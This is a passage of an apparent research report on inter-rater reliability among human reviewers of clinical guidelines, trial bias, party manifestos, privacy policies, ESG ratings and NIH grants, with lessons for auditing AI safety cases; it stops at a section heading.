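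The most informative study of how appraisers behave uses the 2003 version, which has a four-point scale and mostly the same items. *Reliability and validity of the AGREE instrument used by physical therapists* (MacDermid, Brooks and colleagues, 2005) reports on 69 physical therapists who scored 55 guidelines. Two generalists, two clinical specialists and two researchers scored each guideline independently. Beforehand, the therapists scored one guideline for practice, took a multiple-choice test on the instrument and discussed their practice scores in a one-hour conference call.

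In *Evaluation of the quality of clinical guidelines for prophylaxis of venous thromboembolism* (Shakiba, Kabir and colleagues, 2023), a urologist, a cardiologist, an epidemiologist and a general physician scored six guidelines on preventing blood clots after urological surgery. The paper reports the ICC for one, two, three and four appraisers. In *The quality of clinical practice guidelines in traditional medicine in Korea* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2015), five appraisers scored eight guidelines.

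| ICC | Scope | Stakeholders | Rigour | Clarity | Applicability | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacDermid and colleagues, one rater | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| MacDermid and colleagues, mean of six | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Shakiba and colleagues, one rater | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Shakiba and colleagues, mean of two | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
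| Shakiba and colleagues, mean of three | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Shakiba and colleagues, mean of four | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Choi and colleagues, five raters | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.99 |

Shakiba and colleagues took 0.75 as good reliability. No domain reached it with one or two appraisers, two domains did with three, and all but one of the six did with four, the exception being clarity of presentation. They concluded that a panel needs at least four people. Their first figure for one appraiser is printed as 0.055, almost certainly a misprint for 0.55. The Spearman-Brown formula gives their four-appraiser figure of 0.83 when starting from 0.55, and it closely fits their other five domains.

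MacDermid and colleagues found that adding appraisers beyond three did not consistently improve reliability. For editorial independence, the reliability of the average score fell from 0.75 with two raters to 0.65 with three, because single-rater reliability dropped from 0.60 to 0.38. The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that each new rater agrees with the panel as well as the existing members agree with one another, which did not hold here. An AI developer that adds a biologist to a panel of machine learning researchers could see a similar drop, but might still want the biologist's expertise.

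Agreement on the verdict was much lower than agreement on the domain scores. When MacDermid and colleagues reduced the final question to whether or not to recommend a guideline, kappa was 0.20 between generalists, 0.25 between specialists and 0.39 between researchers. Appraisers also seem to base their verdicts on different things. In MacDermid's study, overall ratings followed the rigour score most closely. In Shakiba's much smaller study, only the applicability score correlated significantly with the overall rating. All eight guidelines in Choi's study were rated "recommended with provisos or modifications", although their editorial independence scores ranged from 2% to 93%.

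### Why the published figures run so high

Many appraisals report ICCs above 0.85, well above what one appraiser in the development study could have achieved. Averaging explains part of the gap. A single physical therapist's reliability for rigour was 0.79, and the mean of six therapists reached 0.96. Choi and colleagues do not state which kind of ICC they used, but their figures must describe the panel's average, because the confidence interval for applicability extends down to −1.14 and a single-rater ICC in a panel of five cannot fall below −0.25. Converted to one appraiser, the 0.90 for clarity becomes 0.65 and the 0.96 for scope becomes 0.81.

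The ICC is also higher when the guidelines differ more in quality. In Choi's sample, three guidelines scored above 90% for editorial independence and the other five scored 22% or less. Any appraiser who noticed whether a guideline disclosed its developers' conflicts of interest could separate the two groups, and the ICC was 0.99. All eight guidelines scored poorly on applicability, between 13% and 31%, and the ICC was 0.23. No domain seems to be unreliable in itself, since applicability was the most reliable domain in Shakiba's study, where its scores ran from 3% to 67%, and in *Guideline recommendations on the assessment and management of awake airway intubation*, at 0.86.

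*Clinical practice guidelines on nutrition management in head and neck cancer* (Panara, Go and colleagues, 2023) compared national guidelines with journal articles and book chapters. Domain scores ranged from 0% to 100%, and the four appraisers' ICCs exceeded 0.81 in five domains and were 0.78 for clarity. A study of AI safety documents could get similar ICCs by mixing long risk reports with one-page statements of principle, but this would not show that auditors can consistently rank two risk reports.

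A third cause is that some teams calculate agreement after the appraisers have talked. In the rheumatoid arthritis study, Brosseau and colleagues had pairs of appraisers discuss any large differences and reach consensus before calculating ICCs of 0.91 to 0.95, so those figures measure the disagreement that remained after discussion. *A Systematic Critical Appraisal for Non-Pharmacological Management of Osteoarthritis* (Brosseau, Rahman and colleagues, 2014), by the same group, reported 0.86 to 0.95 for 17 guidelines, and its appraisers also discussed large differences.

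Pooling scores across domains can also hide weak agreement in one of them. *A systematic review of clinical psychological guidance for perinatal mental health* reported an ICC of 0.87 between two raters across all item scores, but their weighted kappa by domain ranged from 0.47 to 0.92.

These causes do not explain every high figure. Khorami and colleagues used the strict form of the ICC, for one rater and absolute agreement, on 23 guidelines. The ICC was still 0.75 or more for five domains and the overall rating, and only clarity was lower, between 0.40 and 0.59. But the two raters were co-authors of the review and had taken the same online training. In nearly all of these studies, the appraisers belonged to one team.

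Scores from separate teams are rarely comparable, because each team appraises its own set of documents. A rough comparison is possible for guidelines from NICE, the body that advises the health service in England, because several teams have each scored one and, as Panara and colleagues note, NICE follows a similar method for each. Panara's panel gave a NICE guideline 100% for editorial independence, Brosseau's rheumatoid arthritis panel gave another 92%, Brosseau's osteoarthritis panel gave a third 25%, and Shakiba's panel gave a fourth 17%. Some of these guidelines may disclose more than others, but NICE's independence from its funder is unlikely to vary this much between them. A panel that reads only the main document could miss declarations that another panel finds in the accompanying files.

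### Judging whether a study can be trusted

AGREE II scores how well guideline developers reported their methods. Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, asks its reviewers to make a harder judgement about each clinical trial, namely the risk that its design or conduct biased the result. Cochrane's risk-of-bias tool, introduced in 2008, has seven items, and the reviewer rates each one as low, high or unclear risk.

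Armijo-Olivo, Ospina and colleagues (2014), in *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers*, rated 109 physical therapy trials that 17 Cochrane reviews had already rated. Two members of their panel rated each trial without seeing Cochrane's ratings, then resolved any disagreements. The study measured agreement between individual panel members and between the panel's consensus ratings and Cochrane's. It also lists results from three earlier studies by Hartling and colleagues, which measured agreement between individual reviewers on 107 to 163 trials each. *Agreement between the Cochrane risk of bias tool and Physiotherapy Evidence Database* adds 74 pairs of ratings in which different reviews had assessed the same trial.

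| Kappa | Hartling's three studies | Armijo-Olivo, within the panel | Armijo-Olivo, panel against Cochrane | Same trial in different reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sequence generation | 0.74 to 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Allocation concealment | 0.24 to 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| Blinding of participants and staff | 0.33 to 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.15 | −0.04 |
| Blinding of outcome assessment | 0.33 to 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
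| Incomplete outcome data | 0.32 to 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Selective reporting | 0.13 to 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| Other sources of bias | 0.24 to 0.52 | 0.32 | −0.04 | 0.31 |
| Overall rating | 0.21 to 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.02 | ICC of 0.71 |

Individual panel members agreed with each other on the overall rating with a kappa of 0.55, but the kappa between the panel and the Cochrane reviewers was 0.02, about what chance would produce. Hartling's 2012 study compared the agreed ratings of reviewer pairs at four research centres and also found less agreement between pairs than between the two reviewers in a pair. Teams that each reach agreement through discussion can still reach different ratings. If a developer hires one audit firm and that firm's staff agree, the developer has learned little about what another firm would conclude.

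The rule for the overall rating adds to the problem, because the least reliable items can decide it. A trial is rated low risk only if every item is low, and a single high item makes the whole trial high. In 45 trials the Cochrane reviewers chose "high" where the panel chose "unclear", and this was the main source of disagreement. The Cochrane reviewers tended to treat missing information as a fault in the trial, while the panel tended to treat it as unknown. Readers of a redacted AI risk report face the same choice when details of a test are missing.

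Agreement was no better for whole bodies of evidence. When Armijo-Olivo and colleagues rated each of the 17 meta-analyses by the risk level of most of its trials, kappa between Cochrane's ratings and the panel's was −0.29. For ten of the 17, Cochrane's rating was "high" and the panel's was "unclear". Risk of bias is also an input to GRADE, the system many guideline developers use to rate certainty in a body of evidence from high to very low, so two groups that disagree this much about bias begin their GRADE ratings with different inputs.

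Some of the disagreement arose because the teams were rating slightly different things. Bias can depend on the outcome. For example, a patient who knows which treatment they received may report less pain, but this will hardly affect a count of deaths. Twelve of the 17 Cochrane reviews did not clearly specify which outcome their ratings concerned, and eight combined all outcomes into one rating. The Hartling study with the highest agreement, a kappa of 0.41 for the overall rating, covered asthma trials for a single review with very specific outcomes. The other two covered mixed outcomes and had kappas of 0.21 and 0.27. An audit question such as "is the evaluation adequate?" is similarly ambiguous unless it specifies the threat and the deployment.

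The revised tool, RoB 2, has raters answer a series of signalling questions before each judgement. *Effectiveness of booster strategies to promote physical activity maintenance* assessed 40 studies with it, and the average kappa between pairs of raters was 0.35. Most ratings were "low risk", so raters would have agreed on 57% of them by chance, and the kappa implies that they actually agreed on roughly 72%. *Lipid Emulsion as a Treatment for Non-Local Anesthetic Poisoning in Animals* used a tool for animal studies, and its raters agreed on 75%. Its kappa was higher, at 0.51, because the ratings were spread more evenly, which made chance agreement less likely. One review is not enough to show whether the signalling questions helped.

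### What training and manuals change

da Costa, Beckett and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of standardized training on the reliability of the Cochrane risk of*, bias tool, ran an experiment on training. They took four doctoral students in physical therapy who had never assessed risk of bias and randomly assigned two to minimal training and two to intensive training. All four attended a one-hour lecture. The minimal group then received optional reading. The intensive group received written rules for each item, adapted to trials of physical therapy for knee arthritis, and practised on ten trials while an experienced rater corrected them. Their training took about eight hours. All four then rated 56 trials, and two experienced raters supplied the reference ratings.

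Kappas ranged from 0 to 0.38 across items within the minimally trained pair and from 0.93 to 1.00 within the intensively trained pair. The gain was smaller when da Costa and colleagues compared each pair's agreed ratings with the reference, with kappas of 0.10 to 0.81 after minimal training and 0.41 to 0.90 after intensive training. This improvement was clearly larger than chance would explain for only two items, incomplete outcome data (up by 0.52) and allocation concealment (up by 0.30).

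The trained students agreed perfectly with each other on whether outcome assessors were blinded (kappa 1.00), but much less with the experienced raters (kappa 0.41). They had learned to apply the rule consistently, but not in the same way as the experienced raters. With two people in each group, the experiment cannot separate the effect of training from differences in ability. The test also favoured the trained pair, because the experienced raters followed the same written rules and one of them had taught the students. Even so, it is the best evidence here that a manual with practice and feedback changes how people rate.

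Armijo-Olivo's panel had similar preparation, with ten practice trials, regular meetings and its own decision rules. One rule allowed a "low" rating for allocation concealment only if the trial used central allocation or envelopes with three named safeguards. If the trial report did not describe all three safeguards, the rating was "unclear". Kappa for this item was 0.79 within the panel, against 0.24 to 0.54 in Hartling's studies, but it was 0.30 between the panel and the Cochrane reviewers. A local rule makes a team consistent, but it can also make the team's ratings differ from those of teams with other rules. Separate teams can still agree on this item, which had the highest kappa, 0.82, in the study of trials that appeared in several reviews.

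Evidence on AGREE II's own manual is more limited. In a companion study, Brouwers, Kho and colleagues (2010) found that users thought the manual was easy to use and helpful, but this does not show that it improved agreement between their scores. Choi and colleagues cite a study in which a Korean scoring guide for AGREE II reduced disagreement between raters.

### Reported or adequate?

MacDermid and colleagues told their therapists that some items ask for a fact and have clear answers, while others leave room for context and opinion. A natural guess is that raters agree on whether a document *reports* something and disagree on whether it is *adequate*, and the item scores can be used to test this. The study's tables give each item's ICC and how widely its average scores varied between guidelines. From these, a reader can calculate how much the guidelines really differed on the item and the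 typical error of one appraiser, in points on the four-point scale.

| What the item asks | ICC, one rater | Real spread between guidelines | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the developers search systematically for evidence? | 0.83 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Are the criteria for selecting evidence clearly described? | 0.72 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Is there a procedure for updating? | 0.65 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Are the recommendations specific and unambiguous? | 0.38 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
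| Did the developers consider benefits, side effects and risks? | 0.39 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Are the patients specifically described? | 0.22 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Is the clinical question specifically described? | 0.25 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Are conflicts of interest recorded? | 0.40 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Does it present criteria for monitoring or audit? | 0.28 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Is it editorially independent of its funder? | 0.26 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

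The guess holds at the top of the table. The three items on the search, the selection criteria and the updating procedure concern things that a guideline developer either wrote down or did not, and they have the smallest errors. Editorial independence, which no reader can observe directly, has the largest. The items in between do not follow the pattern. The item on patients has the lowest ICC of all 23 but an ordinary error. Its ICC is low because most guidelines described their patients well and so differed little on this item. With the same error, and guidelines that differed as much as they did on the search, its ICC would have been about 0.70.

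Conflicts of interest and monitoring criteria are matters of fact, yet appraisers were still off by a full point on a scale whose ends are only three points apart. MacDermid and colleagues report that some appraisers missed information on editorial independence because it was in footnotes, and that appraisers had trouble interpreting these items even in training. Shakiba's scores suggest a similar case. On whether outside experts had reviewed the Scottish guideline before publication, the printed mean and standard deviation fit only three 7s and a 1. All four appraisers gave a 1 on this item to three other guidelines. Appraisers can easily agree that information is missing when it is, but when it is present, one hurried reader who overlooks it is enough to spoil the agreement.

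The word "specifically" in the clinical question item means that raters must judge whether the description is adequate, not just whether it is present. Therapists understood the item, but they expected different things of a good description depending on their knowledge of the clinical area. MacDermid and colleagues doubted that more training would help with this item, but expected it to help with the independence items.

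The Cochrane kappas fit the same explanation. Random sequence generation depends on whether the trial report names a random method, and its kappa is never below 0.62. "Other sources of bias", which leaves the rater to decide what to look for, has a kappa of at most 0.52. Selective reporting requires a rater to notice what the trial report left out, and its kappas run from 0.13 to 0.50. Blinding of participants seems to be a factual item, but its kappa between reviews is −0.04. In physical therapy, patients and therapists usually know which treatment they are getting or giving, so nearly all ratings may fall in the same category, which lowers kappa. *The Evidence Project risk of bias tool* similarly attributes a simpler instrument's moderate to substantial agreement on every item to the items being clear and easy to use, though the two raters came from the same team.

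An item tends to be reliable when the answer is in the text, the raters know where to look, and the manual specifies what counts, including how to score missing information. Scorecards that check AI safety frameworks for the presence of stated elements can meet all three conditions. The question of whether a developer's tests could have missed a dangerous capability meets none of them unless someone first breaks it into smaller questions. Armijo-Olivo's panel did this for missing data. A trial passed if it analysed patients in their originally assigned groups and lost no more than 20% of them, and a trial that lost more than 20% was rated high risk. Within the panel, kappa for that item was 0.71, about twice the kappa among Hartling's reviewers. The drawback is that a trial that loses 19% of its patients can pass while one that loses 21% fails, though the likely bias is almost the same in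 both.

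## Expert readings of party manifestos, privacy policies and company sustainability records

Party manifestos, website privacy policies and company sustainability records closely resemble AI safety documents, because in all of them an organisation presents its own intentions or conduct to people whose trust it wants. Studies found that trained readers often disagreed when judging each of the three, but the main cause of disagreement was different in each case.

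### Party manifestos

A coder for the Manifesto Project splits an election programme into short statements, called quasi-sentences, and assigns each one to one of 56 policy categories or leaves it uncoded. Political scientists treat the share of text in each category as a measure of what the party cares about. They most often use the project's left-right score, which is the percentage of text in 13 right-wing categories minus the percentage in 13 left-wing ones. Benoit (2009), in *Issues and Challenges in Estimating Political Preferences from Text*, put the dataset at more than 3,000 programmes from over 650 parties in 52 countries.

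Nearly all of these manifestos had a single coder, so the data show almost nothing about whether a second coder would have agreed. To test this, Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit (2011), in *Coder Reliability and Misclassification in the Human Coding of Party Manifestos*, asked trained coders to recode two texts from the project's training manual, the 1983 manifesto of Britain's Liberal/SDP Alliance and the 1972 manifesto of New Zealand's National Party. The researchers compared the results with the project's master coding, using 17 sets of results for the British text and 12 for the New Zealand one. The texts were already divided into units, so coders could disagree only about categories. The researchers also excluded the worst set of results to make the test as fair as possible. Even under these favourable conditions, they concluded that misclassification was "a serious and systemic problem"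 and that the project should greatly simplify its scheme.

*Day 3*, a set of lecture slides (Benoit 2011), reports a test in which the master coding gave a left-right score of 25.2 and the median coder's score was 5.96. That gap is nearly twice as wide as the 95% interval that Benoit's earlier slides give for the British Conservatives' 1997 manifesto, which runs from 20.7 to 31.4 around a score of 25.7. The interval reflects only the uncertainty that comes from the text being a limited sample of what the party might have written.

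The coders' median was also closer to the centre, as one would expect from random mistakes. In a text that leans right, most statements that affect the score are in right-wing categories, so a coder who misfiles some will mostly move them out of those categories. Averaging the scores of more coders would give a more stable result, but it would still be too close to zero.

The New Zealand text shows how close together the categories are. *Day 6* (Benoit, 2012) reproduces the master coding, which puts a statement about fighting rises in the cost of living under "Economic Orthodoxy" and one about restoring the country's shattered economy under "Economic Goals". Support for full employment also goes under "Economic Goals", but the party's refusal to accept unemployment as "a balancing factor in economic management" goes under "Labour Groups", and the remark that joblessness wastes productive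 effort goes under "Productivity". A careful reader could defend several other ways of sorting these sentences. The choice matters because economic orthodoxy counts towards the right, labour groups towards the left, and economic goals towards neither. In a manifesto of 200 units, a coder who puts 20 of them under goals instead of orthodoxy lowers the left-right score by 10 points.

In ordinary work the coders also have to split the text into units themselves. The master coding splits one five-sentence New Zealand passage into seven units. When coders split the training document, their unit totals varied by about 10% in either direction. Däubler, Benoit and Mikhaylov, in *Natural Sentences as Valid Units for Coded Political Texts*, tested whether whole sentences could serve as the units. For 15 manifestos, they gave each sentence the code of one of its parts, and the resulting category percentages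 correlated with the originals at 0.98 to 0.99. The project could therefore stop asking coders to split sentences, with little effect on the category percentages, although coders would still disagree about which category a sentence belongs to.

The project publishes a reliability figure with its data, but this kind of disagreement may not show up in it. According to Benoit's 2011 slides, the figure is the correlation between a coder's category percentages on the training document and those in the master coding, so it describes the coder's performance on a practice text, not on the manifesto in question. Percentages can also match when the codings of individual sentences differ. If one coder puts only the first ten sentences of a text in a category and another puts only the next ten there, their percentages for that category are identical, though they disagree on all twenty sentences.

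Using more readers can help when the task is simple enough. Benoit, Conway and colleagues (2016), in *Crowd-sourced Text Analysis*, had many non-experts read political texts and got results comparable to experts'. Readers need no special training to decide which way a sentence about taxes leans, but they do need it to judge whether a test could have missed a dangerous capability.

### Privacy policies

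Raters of a privacy policy answer factual questions, such as what a company collects, whom it shares the data with, and whether users can delete it, but even experts disagree on some of the answers. In *Disagreeable Privacy Policies*, Reidenberg, Breaux and colleagues (2015) asked privacy experts, graduate students in law and public policy, and ordinary users to interpret the same policies. The groups shared an understanding of some collection and deletion practices but diverged on data sharing, and the experts also disagreed among themselves. Reidenberg and colleagues concluded that the policies may be misleading the public, to a degree the law could treat as unfair and deceptive. *SoK* (2019), a review of research on privacy policies, attributes the experts' disagreement mainly to ambiguity in natural language, which also makes the policies hard to enforce and audit.

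Suppose a privacy policy contains the sentence "We may share information with trusted partners to improve our services", and experts are asked whether the company shares users' locations with advertisers. One expert answers yes, because the sentence permits it. Another answers that the policy does not specify, and a third answers no, because advertising does not improve the service. All three have read the sentence competently, but it omits the fact they need, perhaps because the company wanted to keep its options open. Reviewers face a similar problem with the phrase "a strong attempt" in Anthropic's policy.

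Readers do not agree closely on how vague a sentence is. For *Automatic Detection of Vague Words and Sentences in Privacy Policies* (2018), crowd workers scored sentences from 1 (clear) to 5 (extremely vague). Every sentence contained at least one cue word from an expert list of vague terms. Three or more workers gave the same score to 47.2% of the sentences, and four or more to 12.5%. If five workers scored each sentence at random, the figures would be about 29% and 3%. The workers agreed more often than that, but not often enough for an auditor to rely on one person's judgement of whether a commitment is specific. MacDermid's physical therapists also had difficulty agreeing on whether a guideline described its clinical question specifically.

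*The Creation and Analysis of a Website Privacy Policy Corpus* (Wilson, Schaub and colleagues, 2016) introduced OPP-115, the most widely used collection of expert readings. Three law students independently labelled each of its 115 privacy policies, passage by passage, with ten categories of data practice. According to *Privacy Washing* (2026), agreement on whether a passage belonged to a category ranged from a kappa of 0.49 to 0.91 across categories. The students also recorded details, such as whether the company does or does not engage in the practice. When Wilson and colleagues merged the three readings of these details by majority vote, about a third of the mergers came out as "Unspecified". The students seem to have agreed more readily on what a passage was about than on what it committed the company to.

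Some of this disagreement disappears when the question is narrow. *The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (2018) converted the students' labels for 15 of the policies into answers to a fixed set of queries, and the readers then differed on only 7% of them. That figure is not corrected for chance agreement, so the real improvement is probably smaller than it appears.

Experts can disagree even on narrow questions when they differ about what counts as evidence. For *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019), legal experts marked the passages that answered users' questions. They disagreed on the answers to 26 of 100 sampled questions. One user asked whether a company used DNA information in any way other than the policy specified. Some experts counted the company's boilerplate promise to abide by its policy as an answer, and others did not. Reviewers of a safety case face the same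 choice when a developer supports a claim about one safeguard with a general assurance that it monitors all its safeguards.

Raters can disagree about a clear text when the standard is unsettled. For *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records* (2020), two lawyers each judged whether 447 paragraphs from US government records were protected by a legal privilege covering the government's internal deliberations. They agreed on 83%, a kappa of 0.67. In 69 of their 75 disagreements, the same lawyer applied the label. When they talked afterwards, they found that many of the disputed paragraphs came from "talking points" for officials about to appear in public, and that there was no settled precedent on whether such documents qualify. The lawyers needed a ruling on that question. Similarly, two reviewers who accept the same estimate of an AI model's risk may need someone to decide whether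 that much risk is "low".

### Sustainability ratings

Investors buy ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ratings of six agencies: KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI. *ESG In Corporate Filings* (2022) reports that correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, but it misreads 0.38 as meaning that a second agency will give a similar rating 38% of the time. Two agencies would put a company in the same half of the ranking 50% of the time by chance. If scores follow a bell curve, they will do so about 62% of the time when their ratings correlate at 0.38 and about 75% of the time at 0.71.

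Agreement looks no better in *Navigating Uncertainty in ESG Investing* (2023), where the highest correlation between any two of four raters was 0.504 and several pairs were negatively correlated.

Berg and colleagues sorted 709 indicators from the agencies into a common list of categories, then split the disagreement into three parts. Scope is the difference in which categories the agencies count. Measurement is the difference in how they score the same category. One might judge labour practices by whether a company has a code of conduct, and another by how often incidents occur. Weight is the difference in how much each category contributes to the total.

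This example uses an invented company to show how the parts add up. Agency A scores it 8 for emissions and 6 for labour practices, weights the two equally and arrives at 7.0. Agency B scores it 4 for emissions, 6 for labour practices and 2 for lobbying, which A does not count. B weights these at 45%, 30% and 25% and arrives at 4.1. The table shows the change from A's method to B's one step at a time.

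| Change to agency A's method | Score | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | |
| Use B's score for emissions | 5.0 | Measurement, 2.0 |
| Weight emissions and labour 60 to 40, as B does | 4.8 | Weight, 0.2 |
| Add lobbying at 25% | 4.1 | Scope, 0.7 |

Across the real ratings, Berg and colleagues attributed 56% of the divergence to measurement, 38% to scope and only 6% to weight, which scorecard designers often argue about. These shares depend somewhat on the order of the steps in the calculation, and Berg and colleagues note that the three sources are intertwined.

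Part of the measurement gap came from what Berg and colleagues call a rater effect, in which an agency's overall view of a company influences its scores in particular categories. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, 2025), a later summary, describes this as a halo that comes from analysts' perceptions. The halo makes an agency's category scores consistent with one another, so its rating looks well supported even though the scores may all reflect one impression. A reviewer who already trusts or distrusts an AI developer could show the same bias when scoring a long checklist.

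*Navigating Uncertainty in ESG Investing* cites research from 2022 that found rating agencies disagreed more when companies disclosed more, because the agencies interpreted the additional outcome figures differently. They diverged more on outcomes, such as the level of emissions, than on policies, such as a climate pledge. Raters can check whether a pledge exists, but they can disagree about whether the same emissions figure is good for a company of that size and industry. Publishing more test results for an AI model could likewise divide reviewers if nobody has defined a good result beforehand.

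*Beyond Marginal Risk* (2026) cites evidence that when a ratings agency updates its data or weighting, the scores it reported earlier can change, along with the statistical relationships that researchers found in them. A difference between two years of ratings may therefore reflect a change in the agency's method rather than in the company.

Berg expects the agencies to keep disagreeing, because sustainability has no single measurable outcome to check a rating against. A credit rating can be checked against whether the borrower eventually repays or defaults, so agencies that keep missing defaults have a reason to change their methods. A verdict on the risk of an AI catastrophe is closer to a sustainability rating in this respect.

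### What a better instrument can remove

A shared appraisal instrument would remove differences of scope and weight, because every rater would score the same list and add up the scores in the same way. Those two sources make up 44% of the divergence in the sustainability data. An instrument can also fix the unit that raters judge, such as the whole sentence for manifestos, and merge categories that readers cannot tell apart. These changes take little effort, and auditors of safety cases should make them before scoring starts.

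Disagreement over measurement is harder to reduce. Naming the indicator helps, since raters have less room to disagree about "incidents reported in the past year" than about "labour practices". The instrument would also have to state which values of each indicator are good, and for many questions about AI nobody yet has a defensible answer. Organisers can reduce the halo effect mainly by giving different criteria to different people and leaving the overall verdict until last. Hiding the developer's name would help too, although so few companies write safety cases that a reviewer would probably recognise the author.

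No instrument can supply a fact that the author left out. It can include an "unclear" option, but raters may disagree about when to use it, as the Cochrane reviewers and Armijo-Olivo's panel did. Unlike readers of a privacy policy, an auditor can ask the developer what a sentence means. Raters could list the ambiguous claims first, and the developer could rewrite them before scoring begins. Unsettled standards need a decision from someone with authority, such as a regulator who sets the acceptable level of risk.

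Coding rules can also produce high agreement without being useful. In an extreme example from Benoit's 2011 slides, a rule that assigns every sentence in a manifesto to "Economic growth: positive" would be perfectly reliable and useless. A milder version is common in practice. *The Unreliability of Measures of Intercoder Reliability* (Grimmer, King and Superti, 2015) describes researchers who revise their coding rules until agreement passes an arbitrary threshold, settle the remaining disagreements arbitrarily, and then ignore them in the analysis. The paper shows that this can severely bias estimates. In an audit, cases on which trained raters still disagree after several revisions of the rules are likely to be the difficult ones, so the published verdict should show how the raters split on them.

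Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising sustainability ratings for a related reason. A standard would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could learn to manipulate, and it would discourage research into better ones. They prefer to standardise what companies disclose and leave the interpretation to the raters. That suits investors, who can choose the rating that matches their priorities. But a regulator deciding whether a developer may release a model has to choose one interpretation, and the developer will have an incentive to write its next safety case to fit it.

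## Experiments that gave the same case to separate reviewers

Sustainability agencies can disagree because they collect different data and ask different questions. An experimenter can remove both causes by giving several reviewers the same case and instructions and keeping them apart until they finish. Researchers have done this with grant proposals, restaurant kitchens, a chemical plant and students' computer programs. Of these, grant proposals read most like safety cases, since both are written arguments by someone seeking approval, but the chemical plant's analysts made the most similar estimates because they judged the chance of rare and severe accidents.

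### Grant proposals

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sends each grant application to about three scientists, who write down its strengths and weaknesses and score it from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor). Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, replicated this process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. Two scores for the same application were no closer than two scores for different applications. The estimated reliability of one reviewer was 0, with a 95% interval up to 0.14. Even if it were 0.14, the average score of three reviewers would have a reliability of only 0.33 by the Spearman-Brown formula.

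The written critiques were no more consistent than the scores. Pier and colleagues identified the strengths and weaknesses in each critique and found that reviewers of the same application did not agree on them. One of the researchers explains in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) that each reviewer was self-consistent, but that different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses. An appraisal instrument for safety cases could set one rule for how objections affect the verdict, for instance that one unanswered objection to a key claim means rejection, but that would not make auditors find the same objections.

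All 25 applications were good. According to UW–Madison, where the researchers worked, NIH had funded one batch straight away and the other after revision. The zero might therefore reflect how alike the applications were more than how the reviewers judged them.

Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, tested this on NIH's own scores for 2,076 applications of every quality. Reliability was 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for the mean of three. When they kept only the best-scored applications, the estimate fell to zero once they kept less than about 70% of the total. The same happened with scores for 72 applications to another programme. They also point out that the standard method takes the variation between the applications' average scores, subtracts the amount that reviewer disagreement alone would produce, and returns zero if the result is negative. With only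 three reviewers per application, this can happen by chance even when the applications really differ.

The objection explains much of Pier's result, but probably not all of it. Erosheva and colleagues selected the top applications using the same scores whose agreement they then measured. Some applications reached the top group because their reviewers happened to be generous, so this selection narrows the spread of scores more than the spread of real quality. In Pier's study, earlier reviewers had chosen the applications for funding, and new reviewers then scored them. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve, that one reviewer's reliability is 0.34 across all applications, and that three reviewers pick the top 18%, which is about the range Erosheva and colleagues give for Pier's sample. By a rough calculation, new reviewers scoring that top group would have a reliability of about 0.21, which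 is well below 0.34 but still above 0.14, the top of Pier's interval.

A larger experiment used a wider range of quality and still found little agreement. In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01 grant proposals?*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) had 412 scientists each review three of 48 proposals, so about 26 people read each one. NIH had funded half of the proposals at the first attempt. The other half were original versions that NIH had turned down, some with scores as weak as 5.7. For the overall score, three reviewers had a reliability of 0.2, and reaching 0.5 would take 12 reviewers. The experiment replaced the applicants' names with invented ones, whereas NIH's real reviewers know who is applying. Shared knowledge of reputations could explain part of the gap between 0.2 here and 0.61 in NIH's own data, even if NIH's reviewers read the proposals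 no more accurately.

The reviewers agreed most about the investigator, where three of them reached a reliability of 0.29. For a proposal's significance, it would take 21 reviewers to reach 0.5. Forscher and colleagues suspect that reviewers judged investigators by counting publications and past grants, which they can do consistently whether or not the counts predict good research. Auditors of AI developers could similarly agree closely by relying on a company's reputation.

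Forscher and colleagues also counted certain kinds of words in the critiques, such as praise and criticism. These counts would need at least 86 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.5, because each reviewer tended to use the same vocabulary for every proposal. Forscher and colleagues acknowledge that counting words is a crude way to compare critiques, but a reviewer's warm tone probably reflects the reviewer more than the quality of the document.

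Reviewers also agree more often about weak proposals than strong ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* (2016) reports how often pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application cleared a hypothetical funding threshold. They agreed on 81% to 82% of the poorer applications and only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones, and pairs with more expertise did no better. If few applications cleared the threshold, some of this gap would appear by chance. Still, it suggests that a second reviewer is more likely to confirm that a case is inadequate than that it is adequate, and a developer asking to release a model needs confirmation that its case is adequate.

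### Why grant reviewers disagree

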